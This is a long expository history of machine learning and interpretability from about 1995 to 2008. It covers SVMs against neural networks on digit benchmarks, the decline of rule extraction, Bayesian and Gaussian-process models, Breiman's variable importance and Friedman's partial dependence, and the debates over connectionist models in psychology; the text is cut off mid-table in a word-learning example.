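Cortes and Vapnik first compared SVMs with other classifiers on digits from US mail, using 7,300 images for training and 2,000 for testing. The error rates were 4.2 to 4.7 percent for SVMs with kernels of degree two or higher, 6.6 percent for the best ordinary network with two layers of weights, and 16 percent for the decision-tree program C4.5. People misread 2.5 percent of the digits.

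The closest competitor was LeNet1, a convolutional network, with an error rate of 5.1 percent. In a convolutional network, each early hidden unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, and units for different patches share the same weights, so the network can learn to detect a feature, such as an edge, wherever it appears. LeNet1 made only about 16 more errors on the 2,000 test images than a typical SVM, too few to establish that SVMs were better. Cortes and Vapnik had also straightened, centered and smoothed the images for their SVMs.

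The larger set of digits, which researchers came to call MNIST, is a better test because it has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. These are some of the results from 1995 to 2003:

| Classifier | Year | Extra training images | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, Cortes and Vapnik | 1995 | None | 1.1% |
| Three LeNet4 networks combined | 1995 | Distorted | 0.7% |
| SVM, Burges and Schölkopf | 1996 | None | 1.4% |
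| SVM, Burges and Schölkopf | 1996 | Shifted | 1.0% |
| Ordinary network, 1,000 hidden units | 1998 | None | 4.5% |
| LeNet5, a convolutional network | 1998 | None | 0.95% |
| SVM with improved training | 2002 | Distorted | 0.6% |
| Ordinary network, 800 hidden units | 2003 | None | 1.6% |
| Ordinary network, 800 hidden units | 2003 | Elastically distorted | 0.7% |
| Simple convolutional network | 2003 | Distorted | 0.6% |
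| Simple convolutional network | 2003 | Elastically distorted | 0.4% |

In the 1990s SVMs were far more accurate than ordinary networks but slightly less accurate than the best convolutional ones. Burges and Schölkopf lowered their SVM's error rate from 1.4 to 1.0 percent by shifting the support vectors one pixel in each of four directions and training a second SVM on the result. They compared this second SVM with LeNet5 and the combined LeNet4 networks and wrote, "Clearly SVMs are not in this league yet". They added that they had since reached 0.8 percent with a different kernel.

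SVMs were also slower to use, because they had to compare each new image with thousands of support vectors. Burges and Schölkopf's original SVM needed about 14 million multiplications and additions per digit, while LeNet5 needed about 350,000. Burges and Schölkopf reduced the SVM's total to 650,000 by replacing the support vectors with a much smaller set of artificial examples, and the error rate rose only to 1.1 percent.

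The SVM's results were still impressive because it had no built-in knowledge of images. According to the original comparison, it would have done just as well if the pixels of every image had been scrambled in the same way. The designers of a convolutional network gave it part of the solution by building in the assumption that neighboring pixels belong together. For a new problem where nobody knew what to build in, an SVM was the more attractive choice.

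Convolutional networks also had units worth studying. Simard and colleagues noticed that the first layer of their trained network seemed to detect edges, ink and line intersections. But few engineers used convolutional networks, which Simard and colleagues blamed on the difficulty of programming them. Researchers who interpreted networks had mostly studied ordinary feedforward ones, which performed much worse than SVMs in the 1990s.

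The 2003 results suggest that much of this loss was due to poor training. Simard and colleagues got an error rate of 1.6 percent from an ordinary network with no extra images, while a slightly larger network had an error rate of 4.5 percent five years earlier. They thought such improvements might be due to faster computers, which allowed hundreds of passes through the training data, and a better measure of error during training. Their convolutional network set a record of 0.4 percent, but it was trained on elastically distorted images and the best SVM was not, so the record does not show that convolutional networks were better than SVMs. With simpler distortions, both had an error rate of 0.6 percent.

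### The loss of standing

By 2003 Simard and colleagues could write that networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had been out of favor for about five years. They also reported that in 2000 the organizers of NIPS had pointed out a negative correlation between the term "neural networks" in a paper's title and acceptance. Support vector machines, Bayesian networks and variational methods had positive correlations. (Bayesian networks are diagrams of how probabilities depend on each other, not neural networks, and variational methods are a way of approximating difficult probability calculations.)

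This remark is weak evidence of prejudice against networks, though people sometimes take it as proof. Simard and colleagues gave no acceptance rates, and the correlation could also have arisen if the stronger researchers had already moved to other subjects. The remark does show that even the organizers of a conference with "Neural" in its name had noticed the change. Authors who heard about the correlation had a reason to choose a different title or topic.

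Hinton says that by the late 1990s most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation, though psychologists still used it for their models and companies used it for tasks such as detecting credit-card fraud. The popular explanation, he says, was that networks other than convolutional ones could not make good use of several hidden layers, and that recurrent networks were especially disappointing. He adds that SVMs required less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a better theory.

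Hinton thinks this explanation was largely wrong. He blames computers that were thousands of times too slow and labeled data sets that were hundreds of times too small. He also thinks researchers started deep networks with weights that were too small, so the error signal faded before it reached the lower layers. Hinton helped invent the method he is defending, and he was speaking after deep learning had succeeded. But the improvement in ordinary networks by 2003 supports his point about computing power, at least for digit recognition.

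He distinguishes problems such as vision and speech, which have many inputs and complicated structure, from typical statistical problems, which have fewer than about 100 inputs and a lot of noise. He concedes that it made sense to use an SVM or a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of functions, instead of an ordinary neural network for the statistical problems. Much rule-extraction research had used data of this kind, such as the heart-disease records on which Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN. Faster computers might therefore have kept networks in use for vision and speech without making them the best choice for the problems studied in rule extraction.

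### Counting topics at NIPS

*Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025) used the story of the decline to test a new method of analyzing text because its outline was already well understood. Better evidence comes from several earlier studies that used topic models. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each paper belongs to each group, so researchers can follow a subject over time without deciding in advance which papers are about it.

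These studies mostly confirm the direction of the change. *Timeline* (2012) covers NIPS papers from 1987 to 1999 and shows the topic of kernels starting suddenly in 1996, with three papers. *Clustering and Model Selection via Penalized Likelihood for Different-sized Categorical Data Vectors* (2017) covers NIPS from 1987 to 2015. It shows that classification and SVMs peaked in the late 1990s and then declined, Bayesian inference grew throughout, and the topic of neural network architecture steadily shrank.

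The last of these trends is partly an illusion. The topic kept shrinking after 2011, when deep learning was growing quickly, and the 2017 study suggests this was because researchers had adopted new vocabulary. The same problem could affect the results for the 1990s, since a topic model can't easily distinguish people abandoning a subject from people describing it in different words. For example, Cortes and Vapnik called their invention a "support-vector network", but later papers dropped the word "network".

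Outside NIPS, neural networks became less prominent but did not disappear. In *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020), which follows machine-learning papers from 1987 to 2018, two of the three largest topics at the start were about neural networks. Both made up a smaller share of the field after 2000, which the study connects with the rise of SVMs, but they were still among the most common topics over the whole period. *The Top 10 Topics in Machine Learning Revisited* (2017) analyzed about 54,000 abstracts from 2007 to 2016 and listed SVMs first and neural networks second, though the end of that period includes the deep-learning boom.

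SVMs can't have caused the first losses in rule extraction. The last papers on it at NIPS and ICML before the long gap appeared by 1995, and kernels became a topic at NIPS only in 1996, with three papers, too few to displace another subject. More likely, SVMs kept rule extraction from recovering there, because the next group of researchers was working on models without learned hidden units. The timing fits the later decline better, since the number of new methods for extracting rules from feedforward networks fell by half after 2000.

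SVMs also spread to tasks where a readable rule would have been hard to write anyway. A tutorial by Burges lists early uses including recognizing objects, identifying speakers, finding faces in images and sorting texts by subject. In most of these, a single input is a pixel or a small piece of sound, which means little by itself.

### Extracting rules from SVMs

Some researchers adapted rule extraction to SVMs when they switched from neural networks, which suggests that they were still interested in explanation. Núñez and colleagues had published work on extracting rules from SVMs by 2002, and Martens and colleagues applied such methods to credit scoring in 2007. A book on the subject appeared in 2008.

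Joachim Diederich, one of the three people who developed the 1995 classification of rule-extraction methods, edited *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*. His introduction (Diederich, 2008) took most of its reasons for extracting rules from the 1995 work. Rules could explain decisions to users, open a system to inspection, help to verify software, predict where a system would fail and reveal patterns in data. Researchers also kept the old measures of quality, including fidelity, which now meant how often the rules agreed with the SVM.

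None of these reasons depends on hidden units. A lender that has to explain why it turned down an applicant faces the same problem whether its model is an SVM or a network. But the switch to SVMs removed another reason, which was to study hidden units as a possible account of the mind. An SVM's stored examples offer nothing like the features for nationality and generation that Hinton found his family-tree network had learned without anyone specifying them.

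Researchers kept using the vocabulary of rule extraction after they moved to SVMs, which have no learned hidden units. Diederich wrote that most studies of SVMs used decompositional methods, a term that for neural networks had meant describing the network unit by unit. The parts of an SVM that can be described this way are its support vectors and their weights, so these researchers were studying which training examples the SVM had kept.

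Diederich also described a pedagogical method, which treats the SVM as a black box. He had published it with Nahla Barakat in 2005. It works as follows:

1. Divide the data into two parts, and train an SVM on the first.
2. Have the SVM classify the cases in the second part.
3. Give those cases and the SVM's answers to a program that learns decision trees.
4. Convert the tree into rules.

This method is close to TREPAN, which also learned a tree from a model's predictions, but it does not generate extra cases for the model to label. Diederich called pedagogical extraction from SVMs "trivial", especially when there are few inputs. He considered the results of most studies not very meaningful because they used standard data sets with few inputs, although researchers had designed SVMs for problems with many, such as text, speech and images.

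His own example used 914 business news articles from the Persian Gulf. He and his colleagues trained SVMs to identify each article's author, topic and emotional tone from how often each word occurred, ignoring word order. The SVMs identified authors with error rates below 2 percent. But the decision-tree program could not process so many words efficiently, so they gave it only the first 200.

For one author, the method produced seven rules with 17 conditions. One rule attributed an article to that author if "market" was rare and "number" was common. The rules disagreed with the SVM on only 2.3 percent of the cases used to build the tree, but the SVM had been trained on those cases too. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the rules would match the SVM on new articles.

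The rules were short, so they scored well on the usual measure of comprehensibility, but it is much less clear that they explained anything. Diederich had warned that an SVM trained to recognize authors might instead be recognizing the subjects they write about, and words such as "market", "price" and "product" look more like signs of subject than of style. The rules are useful for raising this suspicion but can't confirm it or rule it out. Diederich also pointed out that rules made of unrelated words, taken out of context, are hard to understand however few there are.

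The rules for emotional tone were worse. All four had a condition on words beginning with "estat", presumably from articles about real estate. Their output differed from the SVM's on only 1.7 percent of the 120 articles used to build the tree. When Diederich tested the procedure on articles held back from tree building, the figure rose to 13.3 percent, and the rules missed nearly all the articles that the SVM had assigned to the target emotion. There were only eight such articles, so a single rule labeling every article "other emotion" would have differed from the SVM on only 6.7 percent.

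## How probabilistic and statistical models offered other ways to understand data

In the late 1990s, many researchers turned to models based on probability, which, like SVMs, were an alternative to neural networks. Some of these models were easier to interpret than a network because a person had named their parts, while others had no hidden units. By 2001, statisticians had also developed tools that showed how any kind of model used its inputs.

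### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of how variables depend on each other, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Suppose a doctor wants to model flu, fever and cough. The doctor draws a node for each, then an arrow from flu to fever and another from flu to cough, and fills in these numbers:

- 10 percent of patients have flu.
- 80 percent of patients with flu have a fever, compared with 10 percent of other patients.
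- 70 percent of patients with flu have a cough, compared with 20 percent of other patients.

Each variable depends directly only on those with arrows pointing to it, so the probability of any combination is a simple product (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(flu, fever, cough) = P(flu) × P(fever | flu) × P(cough | flu)

For a patient with both symptoms, the product is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 with flu and 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018 without it. The probability of flu is therefore 0.056 / (0.056 + 0.018), or about 76 percent. For a patient known only to have a fever, it is about 47 percent.

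The missing arrow between fever and cough also means that, among patients with flu, those with a fever are no more likely to cough than those without one, and that the same holds among patients without flu. Another doctor who disagrees can add an arrow. In a neural network, a single weight rarely corresponds to a claim that a doctor could check.

Much of this interpretation comes from the modeler rather than the data. The nodes stand for flu, fever and cough because the doctor named them. Towell and Shavlik's neural networks were also readable because their hidden units started out with names from human-written rules.

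A Bayesian network is harder to interpret when a program learns more of it from data. A modeler can add a variable that nobody has measured, such as an unknown cause of several symptoms, and let a program estimate its probabilities. Someone then has to work out what the variable stands for, much as Hinton did with the units in his family-tree network. A program can also choose the arrows, but with hundreds of variables the diagram may be too tangled to follow. Different arrow directions may also fit the data equally well. In the flu example, an arrow from fever to flu and another from flu to cough would fit any data just as well as the doctor's arrows, although fever does not cause flu.

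### Neal's infinite networks

Bayesian methods also changed how some researchers thought about neural networks. Ordinary training produces one set of weights. The Bayesian approach starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's possible weights. It updates this distribution using the training data, then averages the predictions of many networks drawn from the updated distribution. In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal (1996) argued that this made it safe to use complex networks even when data was limited.

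Radford Neal saw little reason to keep networks small. As he put it in a later talk, *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), the function people need is seldom a sum of three hidden units. He therefore studied what happens as the number of hidden units grows without limit. A network with *H* hidden units in one layer and a single output computes:

f(x) = b + Σ_j v_j h_j(x)

Here h_j(x) is the activation of hidden unit *j* for the input *x*, v_j is the weight from that unit to the output, and *b* is a bias. In the prior, each output weight comes independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance w²/H, where *w* is a constant. The weights into each hidden unit also come independently from a single distribution. The result then follows in four steps:

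1. Each hidden unit contributes v_j h_j(x) to the output. This contribution has mean zero and variance (w²/H) × E[h(x)²], where E stands for the average over the prior.
2. The contributions are independent, so their variances add up. The total for the hidden layer is w² × E[h(x)²], which does not depend on *H*, and each unit supplies a share of 1/H.
3. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent contributions like these approaches a normal distribution, as long as their variance is finite. Here it is finite, because activations stay between 0 and 1. If the bias is also normal, so is the output.
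4. The same argument applies to the outputs for any set of inputs taken together, so they become jointly normal.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Each hidden unit supplies 10 percent of the hidden layer's variance when there are 10 units, but only 0.01 percent when there are 10,000.

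The hidden units survive only as an average. The covariance between the outputs for two inputs, which measures how strongly they vary together, is:

Cov[f(x), f(x′)] = variance of b + w² × E[h(x) h(x′)]

Researchers need only this formula to make predictions with the infinite network. In 1996 Chris Williams worked it out for certain kinds of hidden unit and prior, which let researchers compute the predictions without building a network. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of training examples.

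Neal concluded that the hidden units in such a network are "individually of no importance". No single unit has a noticeable effect on the output, so the units do not represent features of the data. If the network has several outputs, they become independent of each other even though they use the same hidden units, so learning one does not help with learning the others. In a smaller network, a hidden unit that is useful for one output can also be useful for another.

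The conclusion depends on the prior. Neal also considered priors such as the Cauchy distribution, which gives very large values so often that its variance is infinite and the central limit theorem no longer applies. If the output weights of a network with H hidden units come from a Cauchy distribution of width 1/H, the average number of weights larger than 1 in size is about 0.64, whether H is 100 or 10,000. With normal weights of variance 1/H, it is practically zero in both cases.

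Under a Cauchy prior, some hidden units keep a large influence however big the network gets. Neal wrote that these networks can find hidden features in the data and, with a suitable prior, share them between outputs. But they are much harder to analyze than networks whose prior leaves the hidden units with nothing to represent, and there is no feasible way to compute with their infinite version directly.

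Neal's result showed that a sensible model could have a huge number of hidden units, none of them worth interpreting. It did not show that earlier researchers were wrong about the hidden units they had interpreted. Hinton's family-tree network, for instance, had only six hidden units for people, and backpropagation had trained them to a single set of weights.

### Gaussian processes and MacKay's question

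*Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) describes prediction with a Gaussian process as smoothing the data points. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the training outputs, with weights that depend on the covariances between cases. Suppose the model predicts 0 everywhere with a variance of 1 before it is given any data, and the only training case has an output of 2 with no noise. If a new case has a covariance of 0.8 with the training case, the prediction is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If the covariance is 0.1, the prediction is 0.2.

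In a 1996 thesis summarized on The Gaussian Processes Web Site, Carl Rasmussen found that Gaussian processes consistently outperformed more conventional methods at predicting numerical outputs. He also considered their settings easy to interpret. In the usual version, each input has a length scale, which is how far that input must change before the output changes much. An input with a very long length scale hardly affects the output. Bayesian neural networks could have a similar setting for each input, so a user could see which inputs were relevant without looking at any hidden units.

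The physicist David MacKay, an early advocate of Bayesian methods for neural networks, gave a tutorial at NIPS in 1997 called "Gaussian processes - a replacement for supervised neural networks?" In an introduction to the subject published the next year, he asked whether researchers had thrown away something valuable by replacing neural networks with Gaussian processes. They had wanted neural networks to discover features in data, whereas Gaussian processes only smooth it.

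Rasmussen's results suggest that on many problems they had not, since discovering features is of little use if smoothing predicts better. Gaussian processes can also learn features of a limited kind. In 1999 Francesco Vivarelli and Williams used the training data to determine which weighted combinations of inputs the model used to measure the distance between cases. They described these combinations as hidden features, and on two test problems they got better predictions than with a separate length scale for each input.

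But Vivarelli and Williams's features were only weighted sums of the inputs, and the model had no further layers to build on them. A standard Gaussian process, which measures distance with the same length scale for every input, could not learn even those features. In Hinton's family-tree task, for example, each person had a separate input unit, so any two people were equally far apart, and a standard Gaussian process could not discover that two of them belonged to the same generation. Smoothing was probably enough for the small statistical problems that many researchers were working on in the 1990s, but the inability to learn features was a serious limitation for problems where the inputs do not already show which cases are alike.

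Gaussian processes could also help researchers measure how much accuracy they lose by using a readable model. Tony Plate did this in 1999 with additive models, in which each input has a separate effect and the effects add up. These are easy to read because a person can consider one input at a time, but they are inaccurate if the inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. Plate fitted a series of Gaussian processes, from completely flexible to increasingly additive. An additive model describes the data well if the error on new cases barely rises along the series, but not if it rises sharply, because the interactions are then too important to leave out.

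### Breiman's two cultures

The statistician Leo Breiman thought it was a mistake to give up accuracy for a readable model. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. One assumes that a particular kind of random process produced the data, such as a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, and estimates the weights. Breiman guessed that 98 percent of statisticians belonged to this culture. The other treats the process as unknown and looks for any procedure that predicts new cases well, such as a neural network or a set of decision trees.

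He argued that statisticians in the first culture often drew conclusions about their models rather than about the world. A model that fits the data badly may have misleading weights, and the standard tests often miss a bad fit when there are many variables.

Different models can also fit equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five inputs out of 30, and many of the resulting models may have almost the same error while implying that different inputs matter. Breiman saw the same thing in neural networks when he trained a small network 100 times on simple data with three inputs, using different random starting weights each time. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions, each giving a different picture of the data, with about the same error on new cases. He gave no further details, but the result suggests that an interpretation of the hidden units in one trained network may not hold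 for another that predicts equally well.

Breiman preferred the random forest. It grows perhaps 100 decision trees, each from a random sample of the training data, and considers only a few randomly chosen inputs at each question in a tree. The forest's answer is the one that most of its trees give. In a test on recognizing letters of the alphabet, a single tree had an error rate of 12.4 percent, compared with 3.4 percent for a forest. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

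He advised finding the most accurate model first and then trying to understand it. "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information", he wrote. A model that predicts well has captured more of how the inputs relate to the output, so conclusions drawn from it should be more reliable, even if nobody can follow its workings.

### Variable importance

Breiman interpreted a forest by measuring how much its predictions depended on each input. Each tree's random sample leaves out some of the training cases, which can be used to test the tree. His method shuffles one input's values among those cases, which breaks the input's connection with the correct answers, and runs the cases through the tree again. The input's importance is the percentage increase in the forest's errors. Kemp and colleagues used much the same idea in 2007 when they scrambled the inputs of ecologists' neural networks.

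Breiman tested this on records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. There were 19 inputs. Predicting that every patient survived would be wrong 20.6 percent of the time. These are the error rates he reported on patients left out of the training data:

| Model | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | All 19 | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11, its two most important | 22.9% |
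| Logistic regression | 12 only | 15.7% |
| Random forest | All 19 | 12.3% |
| Random forest | 12 only, or 17 only | 14.3% |

Logistic regression is a standard model in medicine, and doctors like it because each input has a single weight. By its weights, inputs 7 and 11 seemed most important, but a model using only those two did worse than predicting that everyone survived. In the forest, inputs 12 and 17 were the most important. Either one alone gave nearly all of the forest's accuracy, and using both was no better because they were closely correlated.

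This is good evidence that a readable model can be misleading about which inputs matter, but weaker evidence that an accurate model has to be unreadable. Logistic regression did better with input 12 alone than with all 19 inputs, and closed about a third of the gap with the full forest. The whole gap was only about eight patients. Breiman's method may be most useful for choosing the inputs for a simple model.

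The importance of an input is also hard to define. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at the company Fair, Isaac, thought it should be possible to leave out any important input and build an equally accurate model from others, in which case the input would have no importance in the new model. Breiman accepted that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition yet. An importance score describes how one model uses its inputs, and another model of the same data may use them differently.

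### Partial dependence

Variable importance shows that an input matters, but not whether raising it makes the output go up or down. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) introduced a way to plot how the output changes with an input as a curve. Friedman developed it for a method that adds up many small decision trees, but it works for any model with a numerical output.

To see how a model's predictions of income depend on age, a researcher first sets everyone's age to 20 in a copy of the data, leaves the other inputs alone, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for other ages gives the points of the curve. In symbols, if *z* is the value of the chosen input and r_i stands for all the other inputs of case *i*, the partial dependence is:

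PD(z) = (1/N) Σ_i f(z, r_i)

Averaging the predictions only for people who are actually 20 would give a different answer. Twenty-year-olds tend to have less education than older people, so that average would mix the effects of education and age. Friedman's method separates the two effects, but it may use combinations that never occur, such as a retired 20-year-old, for which the model's predictions may mean little. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN had a similar weakness when it generated cases for a network to classify.

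Friedman tried the method on 9,409 questionnaires from shoppers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Income rose with age up to the group aged 45 to 54 and then fell, and he found nothing surprising in the other curves. He got a more interesting result from data on 13,317 garnets, a mineral. The model predicted how much titanium each garnet contained, and the two most influential inputs were gallium and zirconium. A plot of both together showed that each had little effect when the other was at its lowest level, and a stronger effect as the other increased.

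A curve for a single input would have hidden this, because it averages over all the levels of the other input. Averaging can even remove an effect completely. The small SVM described earlier computed *p* × *q*, the product of its two inputs. If *q* is +1 in half the cases and −1 in the rest, the average output is zero for every value of *p* and the curve is flat, even though changing the sign of *p* always reverses the sign of the output. Friedman wrote that his method gives a complete description when the effect of an input multiplies the effects of the others, but this fails when those other effects average to zero. He did recommend plotting interacting inputs together, which would reveal the pattern here, and drawing separate curves for a few individual cases to see how much they differ from the average.

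### Should accuracy come first?

Of the four statisticians who replied to Breiman in the same issue of the journal, David Cox disagreed most sharply. Cox had invented one of the standard models that Breiman criticized. He accepted that a black box could be best for some short-term forecasts, such as for floods. But people often want predictions about conditions that differ from those in the data. His example was how much cancer rates in the United States would fall if doctors used 10 percent fewer X-rays. A model can predict past cases very well and still be wrong about this, because the data do not record what happens after such a change. Cox thought it was hazardous to rely on a model for such questions without some understanding of the process that produced the data.

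Cox preferred models whose parts have a clear meaning in the subject under study. One promising development he mentioned was Markov graphs, which are diagrams of dependence closely related to Bayesian networks. He noted that such methods rely on more and more assumptions about the world, though people can in principle test them.

Bradley Efron agreed that prediction alone was rarely enough. He wrote that "the whole point of science is to open up black boxes" and then build better ones. The post office is happy with any method that reads addresses correctly, he wrote, but most surveys ultimately aim to identify causes. He also doubted some of the comparisons between new and old methods, because researchers tend to put more effort into the exciting new one.

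Hoadley supported Breiman's focus on prediction but denied that accurate models had to be hard to interpret. Hoadley's company, Fair, Isaac, used scorecards, which add up points for each part of an applicant's credit history. Lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve these scorecards before a lender could use them. On one data set, Hoadley's scorecard, with 162 weights, slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000. Emanuel Parzen mostly agreed with Breiman but thought that statistics had many cultures, not two.

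Breiman conceded to Cox that simple models made sense when there was too little data to answer a question directly. He thought Hoadley's scorecards were an exception, and that in areas such as credit rating, accuracy came first and interpretability could be "finessed". His example was a money manager who predicted stock prices with large neural networks. The manager explained the networks to clients by showing them decision trees fitted to the networks' inputs and outputs. "Keeps them happy!" the manager said. This is essentially pedagogical rule extraction, but the manager did not mention checking whether the trees agreed with the networks.

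Cox and Efron had the better argument about causes. Shuffling an input or changing it in a copy of the data shows how the model would respond, not how the world would. Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2020), a blog at UCLA, quoted both replies to show that Breiman had neglected causes. But it left out Cox's caution that a single type of study can rarely establish a cause, which applies to readable models too. Breiman was more convincing when he argued that people should check how well a model predicts before they trust its weights, as the hepatitis data shows. Looking back after 20 years in *The Two Cultures*, the statistician Robert Kass also thought these observations were important, but he still objected to putting prediction ahead of explanation.

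### What the new tools could replace

The network that Rumelhart and his coauthors trained to detect symmetry illustrates how much these tools can reveal to a researcher who cannot see inside a model. If all 64 input patterns are equally common and the output is always exactly 0 or 1, shuffling any one of the six inputs would raise the error rate from zero to about 12.5 percent. Variable importance would therefore correctly show that all six inputs matter equally.

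Partial dependence curves for single inputs would be flat, because one pattern in eight is symmetrical whatever the input's value. In plots of two inputs at a time, the three pairs of mirror-image positions would show an average output of ¼ when the inputs match and 0 when they differ. The plots for the other 12 pairs would be flat, so the researcher could probably guess from these three that the network detects symmetry.

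None of the plots would show how the network detects symmetry, because any other model that detects it would produce the same plots. They would not show the two hidden units with opposite weights, or the 1:2:4 ratio between weights that stops different half-patterns from canceling.

This was no great loss for people who wanted to learn about their data, because they could use variable importance and partial dependence to answer many of their questions. These tools needed no rules or special training, and they worked on data that most rule-extraction methods could not have handled. Breiman estimated the importance of 4,682 genes from 81 tissue samples, and reported that some major drug companies were already using random forests for such work. The tools arrived after rule extraction had disappeared from the main machine-learning conferences, so they did not cause that decline, but they gave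 people with practical questions less reason to return to rule extraction.

Both tools were less useful for explaining single decisions because they summarize a whole data set. A lender, for example, has to tell a rejected applicant why the application was turned down. A rule extracted from the model can give that reason, as long as it covers the applicant and matches the model.

The new tools could not replace research on what networks represent. Variable importance, applied to Hinton's family-tree network, would score each of the 24 people in the input, but it would not reveal that the network had learned to encode nationality, generation and branch of the family.

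## What happened to the cognitive-modeling motive

Psychologists studied hidden units because, if a network learns a task as people do, those units might show how people represent the task. This reason did not depend on networks making the best predictions, and psychologists kept training and analyzing networks for this purpose after most machine-learning researchers had moved to other models. After 2000, however, many cognitive scientists also turned from networks to probabilistic models.

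### A network that reads aloud

Seidenberg and McClelland (1989), in *A Distributed, Developmental Model of Word Recognition and Naming*, used backpropagation to train a network with one layer of hidden units to turn the spelling of short English words into their sounds. The network read both regular words such as "mint" and exceptions such as "pint" with the same hidden units, and it had no explicit rules or dictionary. Many psychologists thought that people used two separate processes, applying rules to regular words and looking up exceptions in a mental dictionary.

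Seidenberg and McClelland compared the network's errors with the time people take to read each word. People read common words quickly whether they are regular or not, but slow down for rare exceptions. The network's output was also furthest from the correct sound for rare exceptions. Seidenberg and McClelland concluded that a single process could account for both regular words and exceptions.

This match in behavior did not establish their conclusion. During training, some hidden units might have specialized in regular words and others in exceptions, in which case the network would have learned the two processes after all. Only an analysis of the hidden units could rule this out. In 1996, David Plaut, Seidenberg, McClelland and Karalyn Patterson did this analysis on an improved version of the network. They removed hidden units and measured how much worse the network read each word. Units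 that mattered for exceptions tended to matter for regular words too, so the network had not developed a separate process for each.

### McCloskey's objection

McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argued that connectionist networks are not theories of human cognition, or even simulations of theories. His main example was the reading network. A theory of reading has to identify which features of a process explain how people read. A working network has hundreds of units and many thousands of weights, along with a learning procedure, a code for letters and sounds, and a training schedule. Its designers choose many of these for convenience. If the network then behaves like a person, nobody can say which features are responsible, or which of them people are supposed to share.

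Seidenberg and McClelland had also described their theory in words, proposing that knowledge of spelling and sound is spread over many connections, which change with experience. McCloskey found such descriptions too general because they fit many different networks, including ones that read words poorly.

The reading network soon illustrated the problem. In 1990 Derek Besner and three colleagues tested it on made-up words. People pronounced about 90 percent of them acceptably, and the network only about 60 percent. The gap seemed to show that people need rules, until Plaut and his coauthors changed how the network coded letters and sounds, and it then read made-up words about as well as people do. The original coding had caused the failure, but it had never been part of the theory. Until they found this, neither side could tell what the failure meant, and a success can be just as ambiguous.

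McCloskey still thought that networks could help psychologists develop theories, and he compared them to animal models. Researchers study a rat because they can examine and experiment on it in ways they can't with a person. What they learn may suggest a theory of the human body, but the rat itself isn't one. A network is even easier to experiment on, because researchers can record every unit and change any weight.

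His objection is still raised. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) questioned whether a network's human-like performance supports claims about the mind. A network that worked like the mind would behave like a person, but one that worked quite differently might too.

### Seidenberg's reply

Mark Seidenberg replied in 1993 by borrowing the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between descriptive and explanatory theories, as Goldsmith (1998) recounts. A descriptive theory gives a systematic account of the experimental results it was built around. An explanatory theory derives the results from a few general principles that also apply to other subjects. A theory with one process for regular words and another for exceptions could describe reading well without explaining why reading works that way.

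Seidenberg considered the theory to be the set of principles, such as distributed representations and gradual learning from errors. The network was a way to work out the implications of those principles for reading, which are too complicated to derive by hand. He thought connectionists should not aim for a descriptive theory.

This is a good answer to the charge that there was no theory, but Seidenberg's position still needed interpretation as much as McCloskey's did. A researcher who claims that a general principle explains how people read exception words has to show that the network's behavior comes from that principle and not from, say, how it encodes letters. That requires either analyzing the network or changing one feature at a time.

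Psychologists were still arguing about whether connectionist models were theories in 1998, when Goldsmith responded to a paper by Christopher Green. In that paper, *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, Green again asked what the models were if they were not theories. He also called them "all the rage", though interest in neural networks was already falling at the main machine-learning conferences.

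### A reason to interpret networks, or to avoid them

A psychologist who accepted McCloskey's argument could either analyze networks more carefully or stop using them. If the theory is what a researcher writes down after analyzing the network, it may be quicker to start with a model whose parts all have a stated role. Training and analyzing a network is worth the extra work only if networks learn solutions that psychologists would not have thought of themselves.

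An earlier critique also led in both directions. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that thought depends on symbols that combine like the words of a sentence. Anyone who can think that the cat chased the jay can also think that the jay chased the cat. A symbolic system explains this because the same rules build both thoughts. They argued that a network could achieve it only by implementing such a system, and would then matter to psychology about as much as a computer's circuits matter to someone who wants to understand its software.

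Whether a network implements a symbolic system depends on its hidden units, so the critique gave researchers another reason to study them. However, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jonathan Waskan writes that fewer researchers may call themselves connectionists now than in the 1990s, and he thinks the critique could be partly responsible. He gives more weight to the novelty wearing off and to network methods spreading among people who had little else in common.

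### Models made of hypotheses and priors

By the 2000s, researchers who wanted a model whose parts had stated roles could use a Bayesian one. Such a model treats a person as choosing among hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a prior probability, and Bayes' rule determines how evidence changes that probability. Examples in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science include models of concept learning (2000), word learning (2007) and intuitive physics (2013).

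The work on word learning, by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum, shows how such a model operates. Suppose a child hears the new word "fep" while someone points at a Dalmatian. The word might mean "Dalmatian" or "dog". If the speaker picks examples at random from the things the word covers, the probability of each hypothesis after *n* examples is:

P(hypothesis | examples) ∝ P(hypothesis) × (1 / number of things it covers)^n

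The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100 percent. Suppose the child knows of 10 Dalmatians and 50 dogs in all, and starts out thinking that "dog" is much the likelier kind of meaning:

| | "Dalmatian" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Before any examples | 10% | 90% |
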